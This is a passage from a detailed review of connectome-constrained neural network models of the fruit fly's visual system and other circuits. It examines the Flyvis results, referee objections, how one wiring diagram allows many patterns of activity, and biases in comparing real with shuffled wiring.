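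Direction selectivity also requires specifying which columns a cell receives input from and setting the timing and strength of those inputs, which random values do badly. Specifying only that Mi4 connects to T4 is not enough. When the model was given only which cell types connect, training could place a connection anywhere within about three columns, so the signs-unknown model had 11,593 free parameters in the circuit instead of 734. It estimated optic flow only marginally better and predicted the cells' activity poorly. A network can therefore estimate optic flow about as well with cells that do not behave like the fly's.

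Preferred direction is the hardest property to predict, probably because the task requires some cell to prefer upward motion, but not T4c in particular. The training clips appear in random orientations, and the decoder learns which cell signals which direction. Only the wiring can determine T4c's preferred direction, and small changes to the wiring can reverse it, just as a change of sign reversed the two-facet detector described at the start of this report. Even with every constraint in place, T4c prefers downward motion in some of the 50 models.

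The results of merging cell types support the same interpretation. When the four T4 subtypes shared one set of physical properties but kept their own connections, the model's predictions were no worse. The differences between their preferred directions must therefore come from their wiring. Merging all excitatory types is a far more drastic change, because it makes 37 cell types share one time constant and one resting potential.

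### The claim about connectivity alone

The published abstract, reworded after a referee's comment, still says that the researchers used experimental measurements of "only the connectivity" of the circuit. The ablations show that the model also needed the signs of the connections (whether each is excitatory or inhibitory), which came mainly from gene expression. The best-known result, 32 correct preferences out of 32, depends on these signs. Without them, the wiring diagram and the task still produced direction-selective T4 and T5 cells, but not the right preferred directions or the right responses to flashes.

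Classifiers that infer transmitters from electron microscope images could narrow this gap, since the signs would then come from the same images as the wiring. Referee 4 asked for a comparison with such predictions. The researchers replied that they took their signs from direct measurements of gene expression, which are probably more reliable but do not show whether predictions from images would suffice.

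None of the three predictions therefore came from wiring alone. ON and OFF preference needed wiring and signs, direction selectivity needed wiring and a task, and preferred direction needed wiring, signs and a task. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2024) reached a compatible conclusion in a theoretical study, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They trained one simulated network to imitate another that had the same connections but different physical properties, and found that a connectome often doesn't determine the activity of a network that performs a particular task. *From Connectome to Computation*, a 2026 dissertation by the Flyvis paper's first author, uses more careful wording in its abstract, describing connectomes as useful "when combined with task constraints and machine learning".

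### The referees' objections

Referee 1 raised the objection that matters most for other brain regions. Some models estimate optic flow but still get individual cells wrong, so researchers need recordings to identify the realistic models, and a less studied circuit may have no recordings. Lappalainen and colleagues answered that they had never meant to make recordings unnecessary. They noted that predicting ON and OFF preferences did not require selecting models this way, and that knowing the tuning of T4c was enough to choose among three groups of models and also get Mi4 and Mi9 right. They argued that without a connectome, researchers would have no hypotheses at all. Their reply is fair if researchers can make the recordings, but they accept the referee's point that the method produces a short list of possible mechanisms rather than one.

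The same referee doubted that the approach would carry over to brain regions without repeating columns, or to neurons that spike. The researchers replied that they had used the columns mainly to fill in missing wiring, and that a complete connectome would leave the number of free parameters unchanged. They noted that their equations are a standard approximation to the firing rates of spiking neurons, but acknowledged that the method might work only in the fly's visual system. Referee 1's later question about incomplete catalogues of cell types led to the merging experiments, whose result is discouraging for regions where researchers can distinguish only excitatory from inhibitory cells.

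Referee 4 asked how a generic network with the same sparseness and overall statistics as the fly's wiring would perform after training. The researchers did not build such a network. Their ablations removed knowledge of the real wiring and let training replace it, which tests something different.

Referee 4 also asked how much the results depended on the choice of task. The researchers at first saw little benefit in searching broadly over tasks and decoders, but then trained the version that reproduces its own input. Its failure shows that an arbitrary task does not help. However, reproducing an image requires no memory of earlier images, so this is a weak control. A more informative comparison would use another task that flies plausibly perform, such as steering with a moving scene or detecting an approaching object.

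Peer review did not settle why the models predict T4 better than T5. Referee 4 suspected that the cause was the decoder, which relies mostly on T4. If T4 alone carries enough information about motion, training does little to make T5 realistic. The referee proposed removing T4 from the decoder's input to see whether T5 improved, but the researchers did not report that experiment. In the final round, the referee asked them to explain the difference in the paper's discussion, but the published discussion does not mention it. The dissertation lists systematic evaluations of different training tasks as ongoing work.

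## Why one wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity

In the fly, T4c cells respond most strongly to upward motion. In some of the 50 Flyvis models they respond most strongly to downward motion, and in others they have no preferred direction. All the models have the same connections, synapse counts and signs, and all learned to estimate optic flow. The facts that Lappalainen and colleagues built into the models therefore fit several patterns of activity. Even an error-free map would not resolve this, because the missing facts are physiological.

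Models can also disagree because of mapping errors or real differences between flies. A more accurate reconstruction of the same brain would correct the errors, and researchers can measure the differences by mapping more flies' brains.

### A motion detector that can prefer either direction

A hypothetical detector cell receives excitation from cell C in its own column and inhibition from cells A and B in the columns to the left and right, respectively. A and B make the same number of synapses onto the detector, and each has a weight of −1, while C has a weight of +1. The signals from A and B arrive 20 milliseconds late, and a spot of light takes 20 milliseconds to move from one column to the next. The spot briefly adds 1 to the voltage of A, B or C when it reaches that cell's column. As in Flyvis, a cell transmits only when its voltage is above zero.

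Suppose A and C have a resting potential of 0 and B has a resting potential of −1. Light raises A's voltage to 1, so A transmits, but it raises B's voltage only to 0, so B stays silent. If the spot moves right, it lights A and then C. A's delayed inhibition reaches the detector at the same time as C's excitation and cancels it. If the spot moves left, it lights C first, and the inhibition arrives 40 milliseconds after the excitation, too late to cancel it. The detector therefore responds only to leftward motion.

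Exchanging the resting potentials of A and B reverses the preference. The four combinations give four different results:

| Resting potential of A | Resting potential of B | Spot moves left | Spot moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Responds | Silent |
| −1 | 0 | Silent | Responds |
| 0 | 0 | Silent | Silent |
| −1 | −1 | Responds | Responds |

The connections, signs and synapse counts are identical in all four rows. Knowing that the circuit's task is to distinguish leftward from rightward motion rules out the last two rows, because the detector's response there does not depend on direction. It does not help choose between the top two, because a decoder could learn that the detector's activity means "left" in one circuit and "right" in the other, and would do equally well with both.

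A single recording from the detector would distinguish the four circuits. If the detector responds to leftward motion, then A must be transmitting and B must be silent, even if nobody has recorded from either. Recording from C would not help, because C behaves the same way in all four circuits.

### Three versions of T4c

To see how the 50 Flyvis models differed, Lappalainen and colleagues showed film clips to each one and recorded the responses of its T4c cell in the central column. They then used an algorithm to place the models on a two-dimensional map, with similarly responding models close together. They tried dividing the map into two to five clusters and used a statistical criterion to select the number, which was three for T4c.

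They compared the clusters by task error, which is the average distance between the predicted and true arrows of optic flow. For $N$ time steps and $C$ columns,

$$\text{task error} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \lVert \mathbf{p}_{t,k} - \mathbf{q}_{t,k} \rVert$$

where $\mathbf{p}_{t,k}$ is the predicted arrow for column $k$ at time step $t$, $\mathbf{q}_{t,k}$ is the true one, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference between them. If the true arrow is (3, 4) and the model predicts no motion, the error at that point is 5. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, gives the error of a network that always predicts no motion as 5.77. That number makes the differences between the clusters easier to judge:

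| T4c in the cluster | Average task error | Improvement on predicting no motion |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 | 0.47 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 | 0.45 |
| Has no preferred direction | 5.357 | 0.41 |

The cluster with the correct direction has the lowest error, but its error is just 0.019 below that of the cluster with the opposite direction, a difference of about 4% of its improvement over a baseline that predicts no motion. Even the models whose T4c cells have no preferred direction achieve 87% of that improvement. Other cells in these models presumably carry enough information about vertical motion to make up for T4c.

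T4c's preferred direction depends on two of its inputs, much as the detector above depends on A and B. Mi4 and Mi9 both inhibit T4c, from opposite sides of its receptive field. In the fly, Mi4 is an ON cell and Mi9 is an OFF cell, so a moving bright edge triggers inhibition from Mi4's side. Models in which T4c prefers upward motion reproduce these ON and OFF preferences. Where T4c prefers downward motion, the two are swapped, and a bright edge triggers inhibition from Mi9's side.

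Every model has the same synapse signs, so the swap in ON and OFF preferences between Mi4 and Mi9 must come from the trained parameters. Mi4 and Mi9 probably receive signals along several routes with opposite effects, and synapse strengths determine which route dominates. This also explains why signs can predict ON and OFF preferences well across the ensemble even though some individual models get these two cells wrong.

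The models also differ in how much they rely on T4 and T5 as a whole. *FlyHack* (2026), a study that tests circuit-finding methods on Flyvis, reports that the effect of silencing these cells varies across the ensemble.

### The same wiring with hundreds of different settings

Liu measured how much the behaviour of two other fly circuits depends on unmeasured physiology. One was the head compass, simulated with 155 neurons and wiring from the FlyWire map. In a real fly, a bump of activity in this circuit marks the heading and persists in darkness. Liu tried 400 combinations of six unknown parameters, including the overall strengths of excitation and inhibition, and the bump persisted in 42% of them.

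For the mushroom body, Liu simulated a fly learning which of 60 odours predicted reward and which predicted punishment, and varied seven unknown parameters. The model learned successfully, meaning with at least 80% accuracy, in 95 of 200 parameter combinations. That proportion depends on the ranges Liu chose to search, so it is not an estimate of how likely a fly's circuit is to work. The results do show that the same wiring can produce a circuit that works or one that doesn't, depending on the parameters.

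In the mushroom body, the share of odour-responding Kenyon cells that belonged to the α′β′ subtype had an especially large effect on whether the model learned. This subtype makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. When its share of the responding cells was below 17.7%, the model learned in 69 of 95 parameter combinations. When the share was higher, it learned in only 26 of 105. Calcium imaging by Chan and colleagues implies that the real share is about 44%. When Liu ran 120 new combinations with shares between 34% and 50%, the model learned in only one.

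A modeller who did not know about the imaging would probably choose a low share of active α′β′ cells, because the model works at that setting. The model would then seem to explain learning, but it would rely on physiology that the fly doesn't have. Liu concludes that the model is inadequate, perhaps because it lacks some mechanism that lets the fly learn with many active α′β′ cells. Getting a connectome-based model to work is therefore weak evidence that its fitted parameters are right.

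### Errors in the map and differences between flies

The Flyvis models all share one wiring diagram, so mapping errors cannot explain why they disagree. The cause of a disagreement is harder to identify when models come from different maps. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, separated some of the possible causes by comparing nine versions of the compass wiring. Four came from different flies. The other five were alternative reconstructions of three of those flies, made with different methods of filtering connections, proofreading neurons or detecting synapses.

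For each version, they described how connection strength depends on the angle between two neurons' positions on the compass, and calculated the distance between these descriptions. Filtering the same data in two ways gave a distance of 0.022, and deleting a random 10% of connections gave 0.032. Replacing the synapse detector used for the 2024 brain map with a newer one gave 0.084 or 0.090, depending on how they filtered the connections. Distances between flies ranged from 0.108 to 0.212.

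Switching synapse detectors on one fly's data produced a difference about 80% as large as the smallest difference between two flies. The differences between flies don't reflect biology alone, because different teams imaged and reconstructed most of the brains. The comparison of detectors covers only one fly, so the effect might be larger or smaller in other datasets.

Yad and Nabila then trained networks with the wiring of each of the four flies to remember a heading. The trained networks had errors of 0.3° to 1.6° after 40 time steps, but changing all their weights by 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28°. The error grows because a network can hold any heading only if activity stays wherever it starts on the ring. For that to happen, a small displacement along the ring must be multiplied by exactly 1 at each step. If the multiplier falls to 0.99, activity drifts slowly toward a few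 favoured headings. A heading that starts 30° from a favoured one will be 20° from it after 40 steps, an error of 10°.

The networks failed when the researchers moved their trained parameters to another fly's wiring. The median error was 82° to 92°, compared with 90° for guessing. In a further experiment, Yad and Nabila trained networks with added noise to make them less fragile, and adjusted about 30 parameters, one for each cell type, after each move. This reduced the median error to 8° when only the filtering of connections differed. The error was still 61° when the synapse detector differed, about as large as the 57° when the fly differed.

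The fragility may reflect these trained models more than it reflects flies. In imaging data that Yad and Nabila analysed, the real compass drifts gradually in darkness, so flies use a less precise memory than the networks learned. Before attributing a difference in predictions between maps to the animal, a modeller should still check whether the prediction also changes when the same images are reconstructed differently.

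### How a few recordings can resolve the ambiguity

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a connectome often doesn't determine a network's activity, and they worked out what to measure when it doesn't. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, one simulated network, the teacher, represents the real circuit. Another, the student, has the same connections but not the teacher's single-neuron parameters, such as each neuron's gain, which sets how steeply its output rises with its input, and its bias, which has a role like that of the resting potential.

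A connectome removes most of the unknowns even when it doesn't determine the network's activity. For a network of 1,000 neurons, it fixes a million possible weights but leaves 1,000 gains and 1,000 biases unknown. Changing just two biases was enough to reverse the preference of the detector above.

Recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the remaining ambiguity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, trained the student to match the activity of only some of the teacher's neurons. With a small number of recorded neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance, which it could not do without the connectome. They tested this on several teachers, including two with fly wiring, one from the adult's head compass and one from a circuit that controls movement in the larva. The teachers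 were simulations, so the tests used no recordings from living flies.

Synapse counts from the connectome can let an experimenter infer the activity of unrecorded neurons from that of a recorded one. Suppose two unrecorded neurons, P and Q, both excite a recorded neuron R. P makes three synapses onto R and Q makes one, and each synapse has a strength of 1. One flash activates only P and another activates only Q, each with an input of 1. If R's response is 6 to P's flash and 1 to Q's, then P must have a gain of 2 and Q a gain of 1, so their activity was 2 and 1. If the synapse counts were unknown, the response of 6 could also come from a gain of 6 and a weight of 1, and R's response would not determine P's activity.

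Recordings can resolve an ambiguity only if the alternatives would produce different responses under the conditions tested. If every stimulus activated P and Q together, R's response would always be 7, which fits gains of 2 and 1 but also gains of 1 and 4.

According to Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, the minimum number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the number of neurons in the network. Dimensionality is the number of independent quantities needed to describe the activity at a given moment. In an ideal compass network, the heading determines the activity of every neuron, so two numbers (the sine and cosine of the heading) describe the whole population, whether it has 50 neurons or 5,000. Recordings from a few neurons with different preferred headings are enough to determine both numbers, and more recordings add little information.

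The theory also ranks neurons by how much a recording from each would improve the predictions. In a simple example from Flyvis, knowing the preferred direction of T4c is enough to determine the contrast preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

These results assume that the student's equations have the same form as the teacher's. No model neuron exactly matches a real one, and a connectome also contains errors. These mismatches matter in practice, because when Randi and colleagues fitted every wired connection in the roundworm to the measured signals, agreement was still poor. If a model leaves out a signalling route such as neuropeptides, recording more neurons can reveal the problem, but adjusting the gains and biases may not fix it.

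### Why sparse wiring helps

In a sparse network, each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. Lappalainen and colleagues reasoned that sparsity should make predictions from wiring more accurate, because the network has fewer synaptic strengths to estimate during training and fewer ways to perform the task. The activity of the fly's neurons is mostly unknown, so they tested the idea on artificial networks, where they could check the predictions for every unit.

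They used the digit-recognizing networks introduced earlier, with six hidden layers of 128 units. Each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, so all its outgoing weights had the same sign. They then removed connections in stages while keeping accuracy high, and produced 25 networks at each level of connectivity to serve as the "real" circuits. Of the 16,384 possible weights between one hidden layer and the next, about 13,100 remain at 80% connectivity and about 1,600 at 10%.

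For each of these networks, the researchers built a copy with the same connections and signs but random strengths and resting potentials, and trained it on the same digits. They then showed both networks 10,000 new images and measured how well each unit's responses correlated with those of its counterpart. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were.

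The difference arises partly because units in a dense layer are interchangeable. If two excitatory units connect to all the same partners, swapping all their weights does not change the network's output. Training can therefore give either unit either role, and nothing makes the copy assign the roles as the original did. In a sparse layer, most units have a distinctive set of partners, so few such swaps are possible. Mi4 and Mi9 have different connections, so they are not strictly interchangeable, but they are similar enough that a trained network can use either to supply the delayed inhibition for T4c.

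In another version of the experiment, the copy also received a rough measurement of each connection's strength, off by up to 50% in either direction. Training rewarded both recognizing the digits and keeping the strengths close to these measurements, with ten times as much weight on the second. The median correlation was above 0.9 at every level of connectivity, partly because the copy starts near the right answer and training penalizes it for moving away. Still, the measurements did not need to be exact, which is encouraging if synapse counts are reasonable stand-ins for strength.

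Lappalainen and colleagues place their fly model between the two versions because synapse counts set only the relative strengths of its connections within each pair of cell types. They attribute the model's success to both these counts and the fly's sparse wiring.

The artificial test was easier than the real one. Both networks learned the same task by the same training method, whereas evolution and development produced the fly's circuit. The copy also had exactly the right equations and a map with no missing connections. The digit networks have no time constants, so the experiment does not test whether sparse wiring can determine the delays that motion detection depends on. The median across units was 0.85, so some units may still behave quite differently from their counterparts.

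### Whether the best performer is the right model

Lappalainen and colleagues suggest ranking models by task error when several fit the same wiring and no recordings are available to choose between them. Across the 50 models, those with lower error also predicted the direction selectivity index of T4, T5 and their inputs more accurately, with a correlation of 0.60. Task error therefore accounts for about 36% of the variation in how well the models match the fly on this measure.

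The index has the same value whether the preferred direction is up or down. The correlation therefore supports using task error to avoid models with poorly tuned cells, but not to distinguish a T4c that prefers upward motion from one that prefers downward motion. The evidence for that second use is the gap of 0.019 between the clusters.

That gap is small compared with other sources of variation. Liu recalculated the task errors of the released models and got values that differed from the stored ones by 0.07 on average. Equal shifts in all the errors would leave the ranking unchanged, but unequal shifts could easily erase a gap of 0.019. Training five of the models for 20,000 more updates raised their error by a median of 0.08. Liu also points out that the original team ranked the models by their error on these same held-out clips, so the top-ranked models probably look somewhat better than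 they are.

*Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (April 2026) directly tested the ranking of model clusters by task error. It trained new ensembles of models of the fly's motion pathway under nominally identical conditions and compared them with measured responses. The models performed the task about equally well each time, but the cluster with the lowest error did not reliably match the tuning of real cells. Small changes in performance could reorder the clusters. The paper concludes that task error alone cannot identify the mechanism and that modellers need additional criteria.

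The two findings are compatible. Task error can be related to realism across a whole ensemble without showing which of two clusters is more realistic when they perform almost equally well. But the 2024 paper used the cluster with the lowest error to describe how T4 and T5 work. If retraining the models can change the order of the clusters, another team could follow the same procedure and describe a different mechanism. Existing recordings of T4 and T5 would reveal the mistake, but a similar mistake would go undetected in a circuit that nobody has recorded from.

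Training on a more demanding task might narrow the range of possible solutions. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as remembering a signal or keeping track of position. Networks that performed similarly could work very differently inside. More complex tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights less alike. The wiring of these networks was not fixed, so the results may not carry over directly to connectome-constrained models. Still, the results suggest that modellers could reduce the ambiguity by training such a model on several of the fly's visual tasks at once, such as steering and avoiding approaching objects as well as estimating optic flow.

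### A fly connectome that learns to add

A wiring diagram allows a much wider range of functions when only the list of connections is fixed. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) trained a network built from the connectome of the male fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and about 25.6 million connections, to add whole numbers. They used synapse counts only to determine which connections exist. Training set the strength of each connection separately and could make it positive or negative, so the real neurons' transmitters had no effect.

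The network received an expression such as 38 + 45 as a pattern of input over 47 channels. After 64 rounds of updating, a fixed readout chose one of 101 possible answers, from 0 to 100. Cho and colleagues trained the network on 3,584 of the 5,151 ordered pairs of whole numbers whose sum is at most 100. If 38 + 45 was in the training set, they kept 45 + 38 out of the test set. Over four training runs, the network averaged 92.77% accuracy on 792 unseen sums, and the weakest run scored 78.79%.

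Fruit flies do not do written arithmetic, so the network's ability to add comes from its trained weights and is not evidence of what these neurons do in the animal. The experiment shows how little a list of connections rules out when training can change the strength and sign of every connection. The network had about 7,000 adjustable weights for each training example. Flyvis has 734 free parameters in its circuit, and its signs and relative synapse counts are fixed, so its ambiguity is limited to questions such as whether T4c prefers upward or downward motion.

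The wiring did affect how well the network learned, since altered versions with the same number of inputs and outputs per neuron averaged 67.93%. Cho and colleagues also trained the same connectome, with a new set of weights, to match simple English sentences to simulated touches on the fly's legs. In the strictest test, the network matched two descriptions to the right order of events in 61.59% of cases, compared with 16.67% expected by chance.

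## Whether the measured wiring outperforms altered wiring

Cho and colleagues trained a fly connectome to add, and it learned to do so more accurately than altered versions of the same network. Researchers often use comparisons like this to argue that a connectome's structure matters for what a circuit does. They compute a score, such as accuracy on a task, for the measured wiring and for a null wiring, which keeps some features of the original and scrambles the rest. If the measured wiring scores higher, they attribute the difference to the features that the null has lost.

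That inference is safe only if nothing else differs between the two networks. Altering the wiring can remove more features than the researcher intended, and the physiological parameters that a connectome does not specify may suit one wiring better than the other. Most studies of these problems in the fly are 2026 preprints, released before peer review.

### What a null wiring keeps

A common way to build a null model is to swap the targets of pairs of connections many times, which scrambles the connectome but preserves each neuron's degree, its number of input and output partners. Suppose neuron A makes 10 synapses onto B, and neuron C makes 2 onto D. After a swap, A connects to D and C connects to B. If the synapses move with the sending neuron, A still makes 10 and C still makes 2, and an excitatory neuron stays excitatory. But B now receives 2 synapses instead of 10, so its total input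 changes even though its number of input partners does not.

Researchers can restrict the swaps to preserve other features:

| Null wiring | What it keeps | What a higher score for the real wiring suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | Numbers of neurons and connections | The real wiring beats chance, for any of many reasons |
| Degree-preserving | Also each neuron's number of input and output partners | It matters which partners a neuron has, not only how many |
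| Class-preserving | Also the number of connections between each pair of cell classes | The choice of partners within a class matters |
| Distance-preserving | The number of synapses at each distance between cell bodies | The choice of partners matters beyond a preference for near ones |
| Strength shuffle | Which neurons connect | The distribution of synapses over those connections matters |

Even a degree-preserving null can mislead, because swapping connections also moves their strengths. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about human connectomes, separated the two effects by rearranging strengths while keeping the connections fixed. This rearrangement accounted for 40% to 79% of the apparent advantage of adult wiring, depending on the null, so much of that advantage came from where the strong connections were rather than from which regions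 were connected.

### The whole brain on a visual task

In an October 2026 preprint, *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report a result in favour of the real wiring. They joined a model of the fly's eye to the adult connectome. Each facet averages the colours in its part of an image and sets the activity of its photoreceptors. Activity then spreads through the connectome in three steps. At each step, every neuron sums its inputs, weighted by synapse count, and applies a nonlinearity. A single trained unit reads the average activity of the Kenyon cells and gives the answer.

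Training multiplies each connection's synapse count by a learned number between −1 and 1, so it can weaken or reverse a connection but never make it stronger than its count. The researchers trained the real connectome and four altered versions in the same way on three tasks: telling a yellow circle from a blue one, telling a circle from a star, and choosing the colour with more dots.

The altered versions differed in how they treated wiring length, which the researchers approximated by multiplying each connection's synapse count by the distance between the two cell bodies. One gave each neuron's connections random new targets, which made the total length much greater. Another started from that network and removed connections until the total matched the real brain's. A third moved synapses only between pairs of neurons that were about equally far apart. The last kept every connection but shuffled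 synapses among each neuron's targets at similar distances.

All the networks solved the colour task almost perfectly, so it did not show which wiring was better. On the shape task, where guessing scores 50%, the real wiring reached 64% and the network with random targets reached 70%. On both the shape and dot tasks, the random and pruned networks did best, followed by the real connectome and then, slightly behind it, the two distance-matched networks. Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is efficient for the resources it uses.

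The evidence for this conclusion is modest. The abstract reports that the real wiring is more accurate "at matched wiring cost", but the pruned network had the same total wiring cost and was more accurate. The real wiring outperformed only the networks that also matched its mix of short and long connections. The researchers built only one network of each altered kind, so it is unclear how much accuracy varies between random rewirings. Training could also switch any connection between excitatory and inhibitory, so the main comparison doesn't account for which neurons excite and which inhibit.

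The three-step limit probably also helped the networks with long connections. In those networks, nearly every neuron was active by the second step, while activity in the real connectome spread gradually from the eye. The score therefore partly reflects how quickly a signal can reach the Kenyon cells, and long connections shorten that time.

### An advantage that vanished

In the April 2026 preprint *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman traced an apparently clear advantage for the fly's wiring to the way the comparison was set up. Two networks were trained to report the direction of a moving edge. One used the real wiring from Flyvis, and the other used a random graph with the same numbers of neurons, connections and self-connections. Both started with parameters already trained on the real connectome. After five training steps, the real wiring had an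 error of 0.514 and the random graph 0.698. The random graph's neurons were also nearly three times as active on average.

Dhiman then started both networks from the same random parameter values. The gap in error shrank to 0.002, and the random graph now had the lower error. The random graph was still slightly more active, but that difference disappeared when Dhiman replaced the random graph with a degree-preserving null. Across five rewired networks and three sets of starting values, the average error was 0.516 for the real wiring and 0.517 for the null.

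The study shows that starting from connectome-trained parameters can by itself create an advantage. It does not show that the wiring is unimportant, because Dhiman tested only 5 and 10 training steps, while the original Flyvis models took about 250,000. Networks that have barely begun to learn may score alike however good their wiring is. The degree-preserving null also left at least two thirds of the 1.5 million connections in place, because Dhiman made only 250,000 swaps and each swap moves two connections.

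### Three ways to set the missing parameters

Modellers often adjust the unmeasured physiology until the real wiring works. Liu's November 2026 preprint, the source of the compass and mushroom body parameter sweeps described earlier, examines this wider problem behind Dhiman's result and compares the practice with two alternatives.

In a *transferred* comparison, the modeller keeps the settings at which the real wiring works and uses the same settings for the null. In a *separate* comparison, each wiring gets its own best settings. A *data-limited* comparison also tunes each wiring separately, but only within the range that independent measurements allow. If $\theta$ is a setting of the unmeasured parameters, and $S_R$ and $S_N$ are the scores of the real and null wiring, the first two measures are

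$$D_{\text{transferred}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,S_R(\theta) - S_N(\theta)\;\middle|\;L_R(\theta) \ge c\,\right] \qquad D_{\text{separate}} = \text{top}_5\, S_R - \text{top}_5\, S_N$$

Here $L_R(\theta) \ge c$ means that the real-wiring model performs well enough to count as working, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the settings that meet this condition, and $\text{top}_5$ is the average of a wiring's five best settings. The data-limited measure uses the same formula as the separate one, but only over the allowed settings.

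A small example shows how the three can disagree. Suppose that a circuit has only two possible settings, low and high excitability, and that a model counts as working if it scores at least 0.8:

| Setting | Real wiring | Null wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Low excitability | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| High excitability | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Overall, the real and altered wirings are equally good. The transferred comparison uses only the low setting, because the real wiring works only there, and gives the real wiring an advantage of 0.3. The separate comparison uses each wiring's best score, which is 0.9 for both, so there is no difference. If recordings show that the animal's cells are highly excitable, the data-limited comparison gives the real wiring a deficit of 0.3. But the real-wiring model doesn't work at that setting, although the animal's circuit presumably does, so the deficit suggests a fault in the model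 and is weak evidence about the animal's wiring.

Liu proves that the bias in the transferred comparison is general. If two wirings are equally good across all settings, keeping the settings where one of them scores well always favours that one, unless the two always pass or fail together. With bell-shaped score distributions, the size of the false advantage is

$$\sigma\,(1-\rho)\,\lambda$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores across settings, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and $\lambda$ is how far above average the selected scores lie, in units of $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, keeping the better half of the settings ($\lambda \approx 0.8$) creates a false advantage of 0.04. Keeping only the best tenth ($\lambda \approx 1.75$) raises it to 0.09.

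Liu measured this bias directly with placebo comparisons, in which one shuffled wiring was treated as the real one and compared with other shuffles of the same kind. Any average advantage it showed must come from the method. That advantage was about 0.016 in the mushroom body and reached 0.18 in the compass.

Shiu and colleagues made a transferred comparison, because they set synapse strength using the real wiring and reused it for the shuffled brains in their control. Correig-Fraga and colleagues, like Cho and colleagues, trained each network separately. This avoids the bias of a transferred comparison but leaves open whether the trained strengths resemble the fly's.

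### Claims that survive and a claim that reverses

In the mushroom body model, dopamine neurons that signal reward and those that signal punishment connect to largely separate groups of output neurons. Liu mixed the two sets of connections and measured how well the model remembered which odours had predicted reward and which punishment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the real wiring scored 0.22 higher in the transferred and data-limited comparisons and 0.40 higher in the separate one. This is the most secure of Liu's results for the mushroom body because it holds however the parameters are chosen.

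Liu rewired another part of the same circuit, the connections that bring odour signals to the Kenyon cells, and found no clear effect in 99% of the settings. Earlier experiments had suggested that these connections are largely random, so the result is plausible. It applies only to this memory task, and Liu notes that the connections may matter for grouping similar odours.

Tests of the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons gave contradictory results. When Liu shuffled these connections across the Kenyon cell subtypes, the real wiring did better than the shuffled wiring by 0.09 in both the transferred and separate comparisons, but worse by 0.09 in the data-limited one. The reversal depends on how many of the odour-responding Kenyon cells belong to the α′β′ subtype. In the model, this subtype's real connections help memory less than those of the other subtypes. A larger share of active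 α′β′ cells therefore lowers performance with the real wiring, but not with the shuffled wiring, where every subtype has a similar mix of connections.

Tuning the model until it learns favours settings with few active α′β′ cells, which happen to make the real wiring look better. The best settings for the real wiring are also among these, so tuning each wiring separately doesn't correct the result. The data-limited comparison allows only settings where α′β′ cells make up a larger share of active Kenyon cells than their 17.7% share of all Kenyon cells, because experiments found them to be the most excitable subtype.

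At the 44% share that imaging implies, the real-wiring model almost never learned, but models with two kinds of shuffled wiring learned in 34% and 28% of the settings. Liu attributes this to the model, which may lack some form of inhibition specific to the subtype. That is more plausible than the idea that scrambling the circuit would improve a fly's memory. If so, neither the 0.09 advantage nor the 0.09 deficit is good evidence about the fly.

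Liu found this reversal while exploring the data, then wrote down four predictions and tested it on new settings. All four predictions held, but they were not registered outside the project, and only 11 of the 200 new settings both let the real-wiring model learn and fell within the data-limited range. The pattern also appeared when Liu allowed Kenyon cells to exchange connections only with near neighbours.

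The evidence from the head compass is firmer. When Liu shuffled the connections with the PEN neurons, which move the bump of activity as the fly turns, the share of settings in which the bump persisted fell from 42% to 10%. Shuffling the outputs of the inhibitory Δ7 neurons reduced it to 5%, and degree-preserving rewiring reduced it to zero. With each circuit tuned separately, the real one scored 0.88 for memory and the best altered one scored 0.75.

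Independent data didn't constrain the compass parameters, so Liu could make only the transferred and separate comparisons. The real wiring performed better in both, but its advantage over the Δ7 shuffle fell from 0.42 with transferred settings to about 0.13 with separate tuning. The placebo bias of 0.18 explains much of that difference.

### A mirrored connectome that should work

For Flyvis, Liu used a null known to be almost as good as the real wiring, a mirrored connectome in which every connection points the opposite way across the eye. An input from two columns to the left, for example, now comes from two columns to the right. This is the same as rotating the whole network by 180 degrees, so with the same physical parameters, the mirrored network responds to a film just as the real network responds to the film rotated by 180 degrees. If a decoder reverses the directions it reads from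 the cells, the mirrored network can therefore estimate motion almost as well, and Liu calculated that its error can come within 0.07 of the real network's.

The other null model, a shape shuffle, moved the synapses between each pair of cell types to random offsets. It kept each pair's total but destroyed the spatial pattern that motion detection needs. A fair comparison should rank the mirrored network close to the real one.

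Liu applied the released models' parameters to all three networks and then continued training them. The table shows the median error for five models, where lower is better and a network that always predicts no motion scores 5.77:

| Wiring | Parameters transferred | After 2,000 more updates | After 20,000 more updates | Error known to be achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.33 | 5.25 |
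| Mirrored | 7.01 | 5.71 | 5.60 | 5.36 |
| Shape shuffle | 5.74 | 5.50 | 5.47 | Not calculated |

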